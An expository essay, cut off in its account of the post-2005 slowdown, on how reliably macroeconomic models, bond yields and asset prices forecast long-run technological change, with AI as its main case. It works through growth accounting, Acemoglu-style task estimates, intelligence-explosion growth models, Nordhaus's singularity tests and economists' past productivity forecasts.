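# Whether macroeconomic models and financial market prices are reliable guides to long-run technological change

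## What a reliable forecast of technological change would have to get right

New technology has done more than anything else to raise living standards over the past two centuries, and anyone who plans decades ahead has to guess what it will do next. Two sources of forecasts are available. Economists project growth using macroeconomic models, which are sets of equations describing a whole economy. Investors pay prices for shares and bonds that make sense only if the future economy looks a certain way, so those prices contain an implicit forecast. The question of whether either source is a reliable guide to technological change goes back to the railways, and artificial intelligence (AI) has made it pressing again.

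In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for the US legislature, published *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), which projects that US output will grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. That projection includes an explicit guess about AI. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) puts it at 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over the coming decade. The US government's thirty-year bond yielded 5.295% on 23 November 2026, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). That yield should also reflect views about AI, because anyone who lends until the 2050s has reason to care how large AI will make the economy by then. But it also reflects views on inflation, government borrowing and much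 else, so nobody can tell how much of its movement between 4.632% and 5.664% over the preceding year had to do with technology.

### Growth figures and bond yields

Growth projections forecast gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, adjusted for inflation. Output can grow because people work more hours or because labour productivity, the output per hour worked, rises. The research organisation RAND splits labour productivity growth into improvements in the quality of labour, capital deepening (more equipment and software for each worker) and total factor productivity (TFP), the remaining growth that labour and capital do not explain. Economists use TFP as their measure of technology, though it also includes whatever they failed to measure properly. Long-run forecasts concern trend growth, the rate that persists apart from booms, recessions and other temporary disturbances.

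A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who holds it until the last payment, and it falls when the bond's price rises. A bond that pays $100 in a year and costs $95 yields about 5.3%. If the price drops to $94, the yield rises to about 6.4%, an increase of 112 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Most bonds pay fixed sums, so lenders want compensation for inflation. The real interest rate is the yield minus expected inflation. The US Treasury also sells bonds, known as TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a real interest rate that anyone can look up. In early December 2026, the ten-year real yield was 2.91% and the ordinary ten-year yield was 5.07%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The gap of about 2.2 points is mostly compensation for inflation.

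Long yields also contain a term premium, the extra return investors demand for bearing the interest-rate risk of a long bond instead of holding a series of short ones. Changes in this premium can move yields even when expectations about technology stay the same. In January, CBO (2026) projected that the ten-year yield would climb from 4.1% in late 2025 to 4.3% in late 2028 because the term premium would rise from unusually low levels. CBO also expects interest rates in general to stay above their average of the past decade, and attributes this to both larger federal debt and faster productivity growth.

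### Four things a forecast might be about

"Predicting a technology" can mean predicting at least four things: whether someone will invent it, when it will spread, how much it will raise measured productivity, and who will earn the profits. People often confuse these. Success at predicting one is weak evidence of skill at predicting the others, because different forces determine each.

A reliable forecast has to get the step from invention to productivity right. Electricity and computing are general-purpose technologies, which change most industries but need complementary investment before they raise productivity. Firms have to redesign their processes, retrain workers and write new software. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) explains that this work takes time and money without producing output that statisticians can count, so recorded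 productivity growth often slows at first and speeds up later. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. Someone who correctly foresaw the invention and its adoption could therefore be wrong for years about the direction of the productivity figures.

Dynan and colleagues cite work by the economist Charles Jones showing that output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, even though major new technologies arrived throughout that period. Someone in 1880 could have forecast the next century's growth rather well by extending the existing trend without foreseeing any of its inventions, and knowing about all of them would have given little reason to predict faster growth. One plausible reason for the steady rate is that each new technology began to raise output as the gains from an older one faded.

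The size of an invention's effect on productivity remains uncertain even after hundreds of millions of people use it. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that AI could substantially affect 40% of current GDP, but projects that its boost to annual productivity growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. Adoption then saturates, and growth returns to roughly its old trend. The paper projects that AI will raise TFP and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a more cautious calculation in which AI raises TFP by less than 0.66% over ten years. CBO's estimate of 0.1 percentage points a year adds up to about 1% over a decade, but covers only the nonfarm business sector, about three quarters of the economy.

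Dynan and colleagues examine much larger effects, of 0.5 and 1 percentage point a year on top of CBO's figure. They calculate that the extra half point would leave GDP about 5% higher after ten years and 16% higher after thirty. They decline to attach probabilities to their scenarios. Elmendorf, a former head of CBO, told Columbia Gorge News that his own forecast would include a bigger boost from AI than the agency's, but added, "I don't think anybody can know".

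Profits need a separate forecast because the same productivity gain can be distributed in different ways. Dynan and colleagues construct two scenarios in which AI raises productivity by the same amount, but everyone's income rises in proportion in one, while all the extra income goes to the top fifth of earners in the other. In a third scenario, growth is faster and owners of capital receive the whole gain. Profits also depend on competition. If rivals can copy a technology quickly, its customers get most of the benefit and its makers' shares may be a poor investment, however useful the technology is. A firm with a protected monopoly can get rich from an invention that barely changes the national statistics.

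Growth models forecast productivity. Share prices depend on profits, and only on the profits of companies whose shares people can buy. Bond yields respond to the growth of the whole economy, among other things. None of these directly forecasts which inventions will come.

### Tests of a forecast

A reliable forecast has to get the timing and size of technological change right, as well as its direction. The American historian Henry Adams took the rate at which coal extraction was doubling, turned it into a law of accelerating progress, and in 1909 predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, count Adams as an early forerunner of today's predictions of a technological "singularity". He was right that technology would keep advancing, but badly wrong about when and by how much,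 so his forecast would have been a poor basis for financial decisions.

A forecast's direction, timing and size should be tested separately, so it has to be specific enough to be wrong on each. The Penn Wharton projection meets this standard because it gives a peak year and a peak effect. A claim such as "AI will transform the economy" can never be shown to be false, because it doesn't say when the change will happen.

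Calibration is the test for forecasts that come with odds. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. CBO gives ranges that it expects to contain the outcome about two-thirds of the time. For 2026, its ranges were 0.5% to 3.9% for output growth and 3.5% to 4.8% for the ten-year Treasury yield. By early December the yield was 5.07%, above the top of its range. This doesn't show that the forecast was poorly calibrated, because the range refers to the whole year rather than one week in December. A well-calibrated two-thirds range should also miss one time in three, and ranges that never missed would be too wide. Judging whether the odds were sound requires a long series of ranges and outcomes.

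The last test is whether a forecast beats simple extrapolation. Growth has been steady enough that "the same as before" is a serious competitor, and a costly model that does no better has added nothing about technology. A skill score puts a number on the comparison. The version in *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2016) is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{|\text{error of the forecast}|}{|\text{error of assuming the trend persists}|}$$

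A forecast can be scored by the share of the old trend's error that it eliminates. Suppose the old trend was 2% growth and growth turns out to be 3%. A model that forecast 2.5% missed by half a percentage point and the trend missed by a full point, so the model scores 0.5. A perfect forecast scores 1, one as accurate as the trend scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0.

An extrapolation depends on which trend the forecaster chooses to extend. Adams chose coal. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Fisher and Severini also discuss, accepts that any single technology grows fast and then levels off, but argues that each successor rises more steeply, so that progress as a whole accelerates. A sceptic could agree with Kurzweil about each technology and still infer a different overall trend. Fisher and Severini conclude that such assumptions about time frame and trajectory drive long-run predictions,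 and that technical expertise does not settle them.

### Few cases, and a biased memory of them

Researchers can test a forecasting method on past data. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) does this by hindcasting. For each technology, it picks a past date, fits the model only to the most recent years of cost data before that date, forecasts later costs, and compares the forecasts with the actual costs. Because the forecast years are excluded from the fitting data, the procedure measures predictive power, whereas an ordinary statistical fit measures how well a model matches the data used to fit it.

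Long-run forecasts are hard to test because there are few independent cases. A thirty-year forecast starting in 1960 shares 29 years with one starting in 1961, so the two will usually succeed or fail together. A century and a half of data contains only five thirty-year spans that do not overlap. Tests of technology cost forecasts can draw on many technologies, but a product's cost is very different from its effect on the whole economy. Forecasts of that effect can be tested only on technological revolutions, and there have been only about five: railways, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and AI. Even these are not independent, because electricity and the combustion engine spread during the same decades.

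With so few cases, it is hard to tell luck from skill. Someone who tossed a coin to predict whether each of four technologies would speed up growth would get all four right one time in sixteen. Out of a hundred such people, about six would have a perfect record, and people would remember only those six.

*Predicting the Next Big Thing*, by Denrell and Fang, uses a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts to show that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. The professional forecasts were three years of quarterly predictions of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal*. The forecasters who had predicted the big surprises were the worst over the long run, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. People who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions,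 so they also make more of the extreme predictions that come true. Three years of interest rate forecasts are very different from thirty-year forecasts of technology, but this mechanism does not depend on the subject. The economist Eugene Fama similarly complained that "we anoint" people who warn of bubbles when they turn out to be right, in a 2010 interview quoted by Econlib.

People remember technologies selectively in the same way. Lists of technological revolutions include railways because they worked, and leave out supersonic airliners, which many capable people expected to change travel. A fair test of investors or economists has to include the technologies that excited them and then disappointed, as well as the quiet years in which they rightly predicted nothing unusual.

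### What a market price measures

Fama is also the main source of the argument for taking prices seriously. Fama's (1970) version of the efficient market hypothesis holds that prices "fully reflect" available information. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, describe how competition brings this about. If traders learn that an asset will be worth more than it costs today, they try to buy it, which pushes the price up until it is no longer a bargain. On this view, someone who is sure from reading the newspapers that AI will enrich a company is too late to buy its shares cheaply, because the price already reflects the news.

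The efficient-market hypothesis covers only available information, so market prices in 1930 were not inefficient for leaving out the transistor's value if nobody had reason to expect one. It also cannot hold perfectly, because research costs money, and investors could not earn that money back if prices already reflected all available information.

Whether a market price is right is very hard to test. To show that a price is wrong, a researcher needs a model of the return investors should have expected, and that model may itself be wrong. Fama called this the joint hypothesis problem. *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' report on the economics prize awarded to Fama, Lars Peter Hansen and Robert Shiller, gives an example. Over several years the stock market tends to fall after prices have been high relative to earnings and to rise after they have been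 low. That could mean that investors get carried away, or that the reward they require for bearing risk changes over time. The problem does not arise when two assets with identical payoffs trade at different prices, as Royal Dutch Shell shares did in the American and Dutch markets, but no such pair exists for a bet on the technology of 2050.

Even in a perfectly efficient market a price is not a probability. The Academy's account starts from a general formula for the price of any asset:

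$$P = \sum_s \pi(s)\, m(s)\, X(s)$$

Here *s* is a possible future, π(s) is its probability, and X(s) is what the asset pays in that future. The stochastic discount factor, m(s), is the value today of one unit of consumption in that future. It is low in futures where people are rich, since another dollar matters less to them, and high in futures where they are poor. An asset that pays little when money is most valuable has to offer a higher average return to attract buyers, and this extra return is its risk premium.

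A made-up example shows how much difference m can make. Suppose all investors believe there is a 20% chance of transformative AI by some date, meaning AI that changes living standards or human survival on the scale of the industrial revolution. A contract pays $100 if it arrives. Let m be 0.9 in the future without it and 0.45 in a future where AI has made investors rich. The contract then costs 0.2 × 0.45 × 100 = $9. A safe bond that pays $100 in either future costs (0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.9) × 100 = $81. Dividing one by the other gives 11%. Now suppose that AI arrives and leaves the investors poorer, perhaps because it takes their jobs, so that m in that future is 1.35. The contract costs $27, the bond $99, and the ratio is 27%. The belief was 20% all along. (The bond's price changed too, which is where the argument that expected growth raises real interest rates begins.)

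Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2015), writing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, give that ratio its name in *Market-Based Probabilities*. They compare it to insurance, since a household may pay a lot to cover itself against a flood or job loss that it thinks very unlikely. They want policymakers to use market-based probabilities because these include how much people would mind each outcome. They answer the objection that such numbers forecast poorly by saying that forecasting is not the main purpose, which is a substantial concession for anyone who wants a forecast.

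This distortion may already affect AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) presents a model in which investors buy these shares partly as insurance against a future where AI displaces their own income, and so pay more than expected profits alone would justify. The effect requires incomplete markets, meaning that people cannot insure against some risks. In the model, markets are incomplete because households cannot buy part of the AI industry's equity. A risk of human extinction weakens the effect because the insurance has no value if nobody survives. Nobody has shown how much of the price of AI shares comes from this motive, but it means a high price cannot be taken as evidence of a high probability that AI will advance that far.

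Prices in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, should come closest to probabilities. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists the conditions under which price equals probability: traders are indifferent to risk and start from common beliefs, trading is competitive and liquid, and there are no fees. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) adds that a buyer's money is locked up until the contract settles, so the price is a probability multiplied by a discount for the wait. At an interest rate of 4%, a contract on an event certain to happen in five years should trade at about 82 cents. The discount grows with the horizon, which is a problem for long-run questions about technology.

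Prices and projections also summarize the range of possible futures differently. CBO aims for the middle of the likely outcomes, whereas a price averages over all of them. Suppose there is a 95% chance that growth runs at 1.8% a year and a 5% chance that AI pushes it to 10%. The middle outcome is still 1.8%, but the average is 2.2%. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* reports a similar pattern for inflation. On the exchange Kalshi, recent inflation news raised the odds that traders gave to very high readings but hardly changed the odds of inflation exceeding the professional consensus. A small chance of explosive growth can therefore move bond prices, though the effect is muted because extra money is worth less to people in futures where they are rich. An official projection by people with the same beliefs would stay at 1.8%.

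## How macroeconomic models represent technology

CBO's growth projection depends on its economists' assumption about how fast technology will improve. In most macroeconomic models, the modeller likewise chooses a path for technology, and the equations show how it would affect output, wages and investment. Such a model can predict the effects of a one-point rise in productivity growth very well without giving any reason to expect that rise.

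### Technology as a leftover, a trend and a shock

Growth accounting, which Robert Solow made standard in the 1950s, explains past growth. It assumes that output Y depends on capital K, hours worked L and a technology term A that multiplies both:

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_A = g_Y - \alpha\, g_K - (1-\alpha)\, g_L$$

Each g is a yearly growth rate, and α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, roughly 0.4 in the United States. Suppose output grows by 2.5%, capital by 3% and hours by 0.5%. Capital accounts for 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points of output growth and hours for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which leaves 1 point for A. This remainder includes both TFP growth and any errors in measuring output, capital or hours.

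AI makes errors in measuring capital more likely. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, point out that the national accounts have no separate entry for AI and count it under software, computers and data. When a firm rents AI through the cloud, statisticians may record the cost as a current expense even though the firm is using capital.

Forecasting with growth accounting requires an assumption about future total factor productivity (A). Official forecasters usually extend its recent trend and adjust it where they see a reason. For example, CBO staff use their judgement to set an adjustment for AI of 0.1 percentage points a year, which is then an input to the projection.

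Central banks use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead while random disturbances hit the economy. Technology usually follows a trend plus a shock:

$$\ln a_t = \rho \ln a_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here a is the ratio of technology to its trend in quarter t, ε is a random draw that averages zero, and ρ controls how slowly a disturbance fades. With ρ = 0.95, a 1% improvement shrinks to about 0.8% after a year and 0.36% after five. This suits central banks, which mostly ask how inflation and employment react to a surprise. But the model always forecasts a return to trend. Some versions also let the trend drift at random. A technology such as electricity could enter the model only as a long run of positive draws, or because an economist changed the trend by hand.

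### Technology as the product of research

Charles Jones, whose work on steady long-run growth came up earlier, proposed in 1995 a model in which researchers produce technology. Economists call the approach semi-endogenous growth theory. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives its central equation as

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where Ȧ is the amount of technology added per year, L is now the number of researchers, and δ is how productive they are. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

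Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δL^λ/A^β. It stays constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, so if the number of researchers grows at rate n, long-run technology growth is

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda n}{\beta}$$

Suppose the number of researchers grows at n = 4% a year, the returns to research effort are λ = 0.75, and ideas get harder to find at a rate set by β = 3. Technology then grows at λn/β = 1% a year. A one-time doubling of the number of researchers would speed up growth for a while, but ideas would also get harder to find faster, and growth would fall back to 1%, leaving technology at a higher level. In this model, long-run growth requires the research workforce to keep growing.

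Jones's theory explains growth and helps clarify how AI might affect it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts inventions like the light bulb, which raise the level of productivity once, with inventions like the dynamo or the microscope, which have longer-lived effects because they prompt further inventions or improve research itself. In Jones's equation, a better microscope raises δ, which speeds up growth only temporarily, though possibly for decades. To forecast growth with the theory, however, someone must still supply values of n, λ and β for the next thirty years.

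### Acemoglu's calculation

Another method estimates a technology's economy-wide effect from its effects on individual tasks. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) uses it to reach the cautious estimate, mentioned earlier, that AI will add no more than 0.66% to TFP over ten years. The paper relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a fall in the cost of some activities raises economy-wide productivity by the cost saving times those activities' share of GDP. If AI cut the cost of a tenth of the economy by 20%, TFP would rise by about 2%.

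Acemoglu needs four numbers. The first is the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, which is 20%. It comes from researchers who had GPT-4 rate 19,265 job tasks, and Acemoglu counts only tasks where AI could affect more than half of the activities. The second is the fraction of those tasks in which using AI will pay within ten years, 23%, from a study of computer vision. Experiments with customer-service agents and with people writing short business documents supply the third, an average labour saving of 27%. Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of the affected tasks, so the overall saving is 14.4%. Multiplying everything gives

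$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066$$

AI affects 4.6% of tasks and raises TFP by 0.66% in total, or about 0.064 percentage points a year. GDP rises more, by 0.93% to 1.56%, because firms also invest in more capital.

Acemoglu then argues that 0.66% is too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with clear measures of success. If at most 73% of the affected tasks are easy, and the rest yield a quarter as much gain, the total falls to at most 0.66% × (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25) ≈ 0.53%.

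Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula as Acemoglu with different inputs. They take the share of tasks exposed to AI to be 60%, based on a study that rates the abilities a job requires. They assume that AI will be cost-effective in half of these tasks, because computing costs keep falling by about 22% a year. They also include an experiment with programmers, which raises the average labour saving to 40%. The table replaces Acemoglu's inputs with theirs, one at a time and then together.

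| Input changed | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.66% |
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 1.99% |
| Share where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 1.44% |
| Labour saving | 27% | 40% | 0.98% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 0.71% |
| All four | | | 6.8% |

No single change to the inputs makes AI's estimated effect large, but the model multiplies the inputs together, so the combined changes raise the estimate tenfold, to 0.68 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points when they use the lowest and highest input values they find plausible.

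Acemoglu's 23% is the hardest input to defend because it assumes that AI will be no cheaper to use in ten years. If computing costs halved every year, AI would be cost-effective in about 80% of exposed tasks rather than 23%, and that alone would raise the gain to 2.3%. Aghion and Bunel's 60% is a broad measure that includes many jobs AI helps only slightly, so applying a 40% saving to all of them probably overstates the total.

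The formula's estimates vary widely with its inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments in which each year of progress in leading models cut the time professionals needed for a task by about 8%. Projecting this forward gives a 175% rise in productivity on affected tasks, and 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 is a gain of about 20% in ten years. This calculation leaves out the share of tasks where using AI is profitable. Including Acemoglu's 23% for that share lowers the gain to 4.6%. The formula also calls for a saving rather than a productivity increase, and a 175% rise in productivity is equivalent to a 64% saving in time. Using 64% without the 23% gives about 7%.

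Other estimates fall between these extremes. *Miracle or Myth?*, by three OECD economists, includes likely adoption rates and the links between industries, and estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells the Claude models, used data on how people use them to estimate 0.7 to 1.8 points of productivity growth, according to *AI Economics* (2026). Aghion and Bunel also used a method that compares AI with past technologies instead of modeling tasks. They estimate that AI would add 1.3 points a year if it matches the electricity wave in 1920s Europe, and 0.8 if it matches the American computing boom of 1996 to 2007.

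All the task calculations leave out the possibility that AI speeds up science. Acemoglu excludes it because large effects seem unlikely within ten years. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that the result is literally defensible but misleading if many gains arrive in years ten to fifteen. Aghion and Bunel also leave this channel out and say that their estimate may be a lower bound as a result. Acemoglu says it is "impossible to have accurate estimates" of the inputs, so the calculation is most useful for identifying which number to debate.

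### When AI does the research

Models that include this channel can produce growth rates with no precedent. Ord describes how. Suppose AI can do AI research as well as people can, and let A be the computational efficiency of the AI. The supply of researchers is then the available computing power C times A. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

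Better AI now supplies more researchers, who make better AI. If λ is larger than β, the exponent exceeds 1 and growth accelerates until A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. If r is the exponent and g₀ is the starting growth rate, the singularity is 1/(g₀(r − 1)) years away. At a starting rate of 10% a year, that is 20 years for r = 1.5 and 100 years for r = 1.1. If r is below 1, growth slows instead. Economists can measure λ and β only roughly, and small differences in them can determine whether the model predicts accelerating or slowing growth.

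Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects progress to become literally infinite, and expects the equation to stop fitting reality before that point. Ord also shows that singular growth is harder to reach than the equation suggests, because building and training each new AI takes time. Unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, progress can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity in a finite time.

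*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reviews estimates of the quantities such models depend on and uses the available data to check whether acceleration would sustain itself. In its model, this happens if a one-unit rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable AI models are, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Existing data suggest a smaller effect, but the estimate is tentative because AI companies don't publish some of the most important figures, including how fast their algorithms become more efficient and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

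Faster AI research would still have to reach the rest of the economy, and here bottlenecks matter. Suppose a share s of tasks becomes x times more productive while the rest stay as they are, and tasks are hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution of one half). Output then rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s/x + (1-s)}$$

If AI makes 90% of tasks ten times more productive, output rises 5.3-fold. If it makes them infinitely productive, output rises only tenfold, because the other 10% of tasks limit it. Growth can stay fast only if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks.

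Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to both production and research. They found that AI could in principle cause a singularity, but that the sectors hardest to improve keep growth bounded. Jones and Christopher Tonetti reached a similar result in 2026, as did Jones alone in a paper on "weak links", according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). Bontadini and colleagues find that how American firms have so far combined AI with other inputs is consistent with weak links, and with too little investment in reorganising work.

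The opposing argument starts from machines that can do every task, including building more machines. Labour then stops limiting output, which becomes proportional to capital, and the economy grows at the rate

$$g = s_K a - d$$

where s_K is the share of output people invest, a is the output each unit of capital produces in a year, and d is the rate at which capital wears out. Investing 20% of output with a = 0.4 and d = 5% gives ordinary growth of 3%. If better technology raised a to 2, the same investment rate would give 35%.

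In a survey revised in 2026, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek derive the conditions under which extensive automation moves an economy into a new growth regime. Growth through capital typically requires that capital can easily replace labour. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) weakens this requirement with a model in which production generates data, data improve the machines, and more machines generate more data. In this model, neither data nor capital could sustain runaway growth alone, but together they can, even if tasks start out hard to substitute. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a model in which a singularity still occurs despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

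The dispute is about whether some tasks will stay hard to automate for decades, not about the algebra. That is a question about AI and robots, and growth theory cannot answer it. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* reached a modest version of the same conclusion, that economics gives no good reason to rule out explosive growth this century.

### Nordhaus's tests

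Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for evidence that could show in advance whether an economy is heading for a singularity. The cost of computation fell by about 53% a year from 1940 to 2014 without any explosion in growth. For computing to take over the economy, buyers have to respond strongly to the falling price. If the price halves and firms buy 1.5 times as much, their spending on computing falls by a quarter and computing matters less to GDP. If they buy three times as much, spending rises by half. Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching singularity, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since rechecked three of them with American data.

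| Nordhaus's test | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Dropped: hard to estimate consistently |
| Productivity growth rises | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Strong evidence |
| Capital rises relative to output | Dropped: could go either way |
| Information capital's share rises | Mild on two measures, strong on one |
| Unmeasured productivity gains rise | Dropped: no regular data |

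In an earlier draft, Nordhaus counted four tests for a singularity as failed or ambiguous and two as barely passed. The two barely passed tests measured capital's share of income and the share of information capital, which at their recent pace would have taken about a century to reach levels typical of a singularity. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* adds other indicators, such as electricity generation and real interest rates, for a total of twelve. It rates two as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and its team sees no decisive evidence of transformation. It compares each indicator with a range simulated from data up to 2019, and rates the evidence as strong if the latest reading is in the top 5% of that range. Because the range is centred on the 2010 level, a rise that began long before ChatGPT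 can score as strong, and both strong ratings are for shares that continued their old upward trend. About 2.4 of the twelve indicators should reach "mild" or better by chance. Six did, but several of them measure overlapping kinds of capital, so they aren't six separate pieces of evidence.

The dropped capital-to-output test shows how much the tests depend on theory. Nordhaus expected capital to rise relative to output, but the Stanford team expects it eventually to fall because each machine would produce more. The same statistic could therefore count for or against a singularity. The productivity test can also mislead. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes the 2022 to 2025 productivity gains largely to falling hours, whereas rising output led the acceleration of the 1990s.

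### What forecasters expect from AI now

Professional forecasters have raised their expectations slightly. Kishor notes in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* that their median forecast of productivity growth over ten years rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026. For GDP, the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* gives annual growth of 2.1% to 2.4% from 2026 to 2029. The Livingston Survey of June 2026, which the Philadelphia Fed also runs, puts growth over the next ten years at 2.00%, the same as six months earlier.

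*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the most detailed survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers questioned 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting, and 401 members of the public about AI. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 and GDP growth of 2.5% a year. The paper gives the typical baseline from government agencies and private forecasters as 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

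The researchers also asked experts what would happen if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The experts forecast growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, with only 55% of adults in the labour force. That growth rate is about a percentage point higher than in 2025, and far below the 30% or more that some models of full automation allow. Respondents disagreed widely, and Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the finding that only 5.2% of the variance lay between AI scenarios. Most of the disagreement about growth would therefore have remained even if they had all agreed on how capable AI would become.

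Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* reverses the usual procedure by inferring technological change from firms' investment. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and expected to spend about twice that in 2026, which would risk bankruptcy unless profits grew to match. Wachter and Wachter find that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the spending. How reliable this inference is depends on the judgement of the executives who approved the spending.

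## How well economists have forecast shifts in productivity growth

Economists have published long-run productivity forecasts since at least 1970, so their record can be checked. US labour productivity growth has changed pace three times since then. In the nonfarm business sector, it averaged 2.8% a year in the 25 years to 1973, about 1.5% from then until the mid-1990s, more than 3% from 1997 to 2005, and 1.4% from 2006 to 2022 (CBO, 2023). Output per hour doubles in 23 years at 3% annual growth and in 47 years at 1.5%. Economists still disagree by a year or two about when each shift happened, so the dates below are approximate.

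### The slowdown after 1973

Few forecasters in the 1970s wrote down a figure for long-run productivity growth. The most consistent record comes from the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the Council's estimates from its annual reports. In early 1970 the Council expected 2.8% a year. It cut that to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979, reaching the right number about six years after the slowdown began. Some academics were slower. George Perry was still very optimistic in 1977, and a consensus formed only at the end of the decade.

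Most forecasters had assumed that the productivity trend of earlier decades would continue. CBO (2002) found that its five-year growth forecasts from the late 1970s were about 3 percentage points a year too high. Trend productivity growth fell by only about 1.3 points, which explains less than half of that error. The recessions of 1980 and 1981–82 probably explain much of the rest.

Kahn and Rich write in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* that many economists believe this mistake led policymakers to overestimate how fast the economy could grow and therefore keep interest rates too low, which contributed to double-digit inflation.

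### The pickup after 1995

The table shows three sets of forecasts for the 1990s, from CBO, the Council and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, each made at the start of the year. The last column gives the output of a simple updating rule, explained below.

| Year | CBO | Council | Survey (mean) | Updating rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
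| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 2002 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 2004 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Forecasts of productivity growth fell slightly in 1997, when the acceleration had already begun, and rose substantially only in early 2000, shortly before the stock market peaked. Individual experts' estimates followed the same path. Alan Blinder put trend growth at 1.1% in 1997, and Robert Gordon put it at 1.85% in 1999, 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003.

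In early 1995, the professional forecasters expected productivity to grow by 1.6% a year. Business-sector productivity grew by 3.22% a year from 1995 to 2004, according to *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017). Over ten years, that gap leaves output per hour about 17% above the forecast. The forecast was only slightly better than extending the old trend of 1.5%, and it gets 0.06 on the skill score described earlier, where 0 means no better than extrapolation and 1 means perfect.

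### The slowdown after 2005

In February 2004 professional forecasters' mean projection of annual productivity growth over the next ten years reached 2.6%, the highest since the survey first asked the question in 1992. Growth began to slow at about that time, and business-sector productivity grew by only 1.33% a year from 2004 to 2015.

Equitable Growth's *Productivity lost?* describes how the economist John Fernald later dated the break to about 2004, before the financial crisis, and blamed it on fading gains from information technology. According to CBO, the causes are not fully understood, but partial explanations include the deep recession of 2007–2009, slower labour force growth, and weaker investment.

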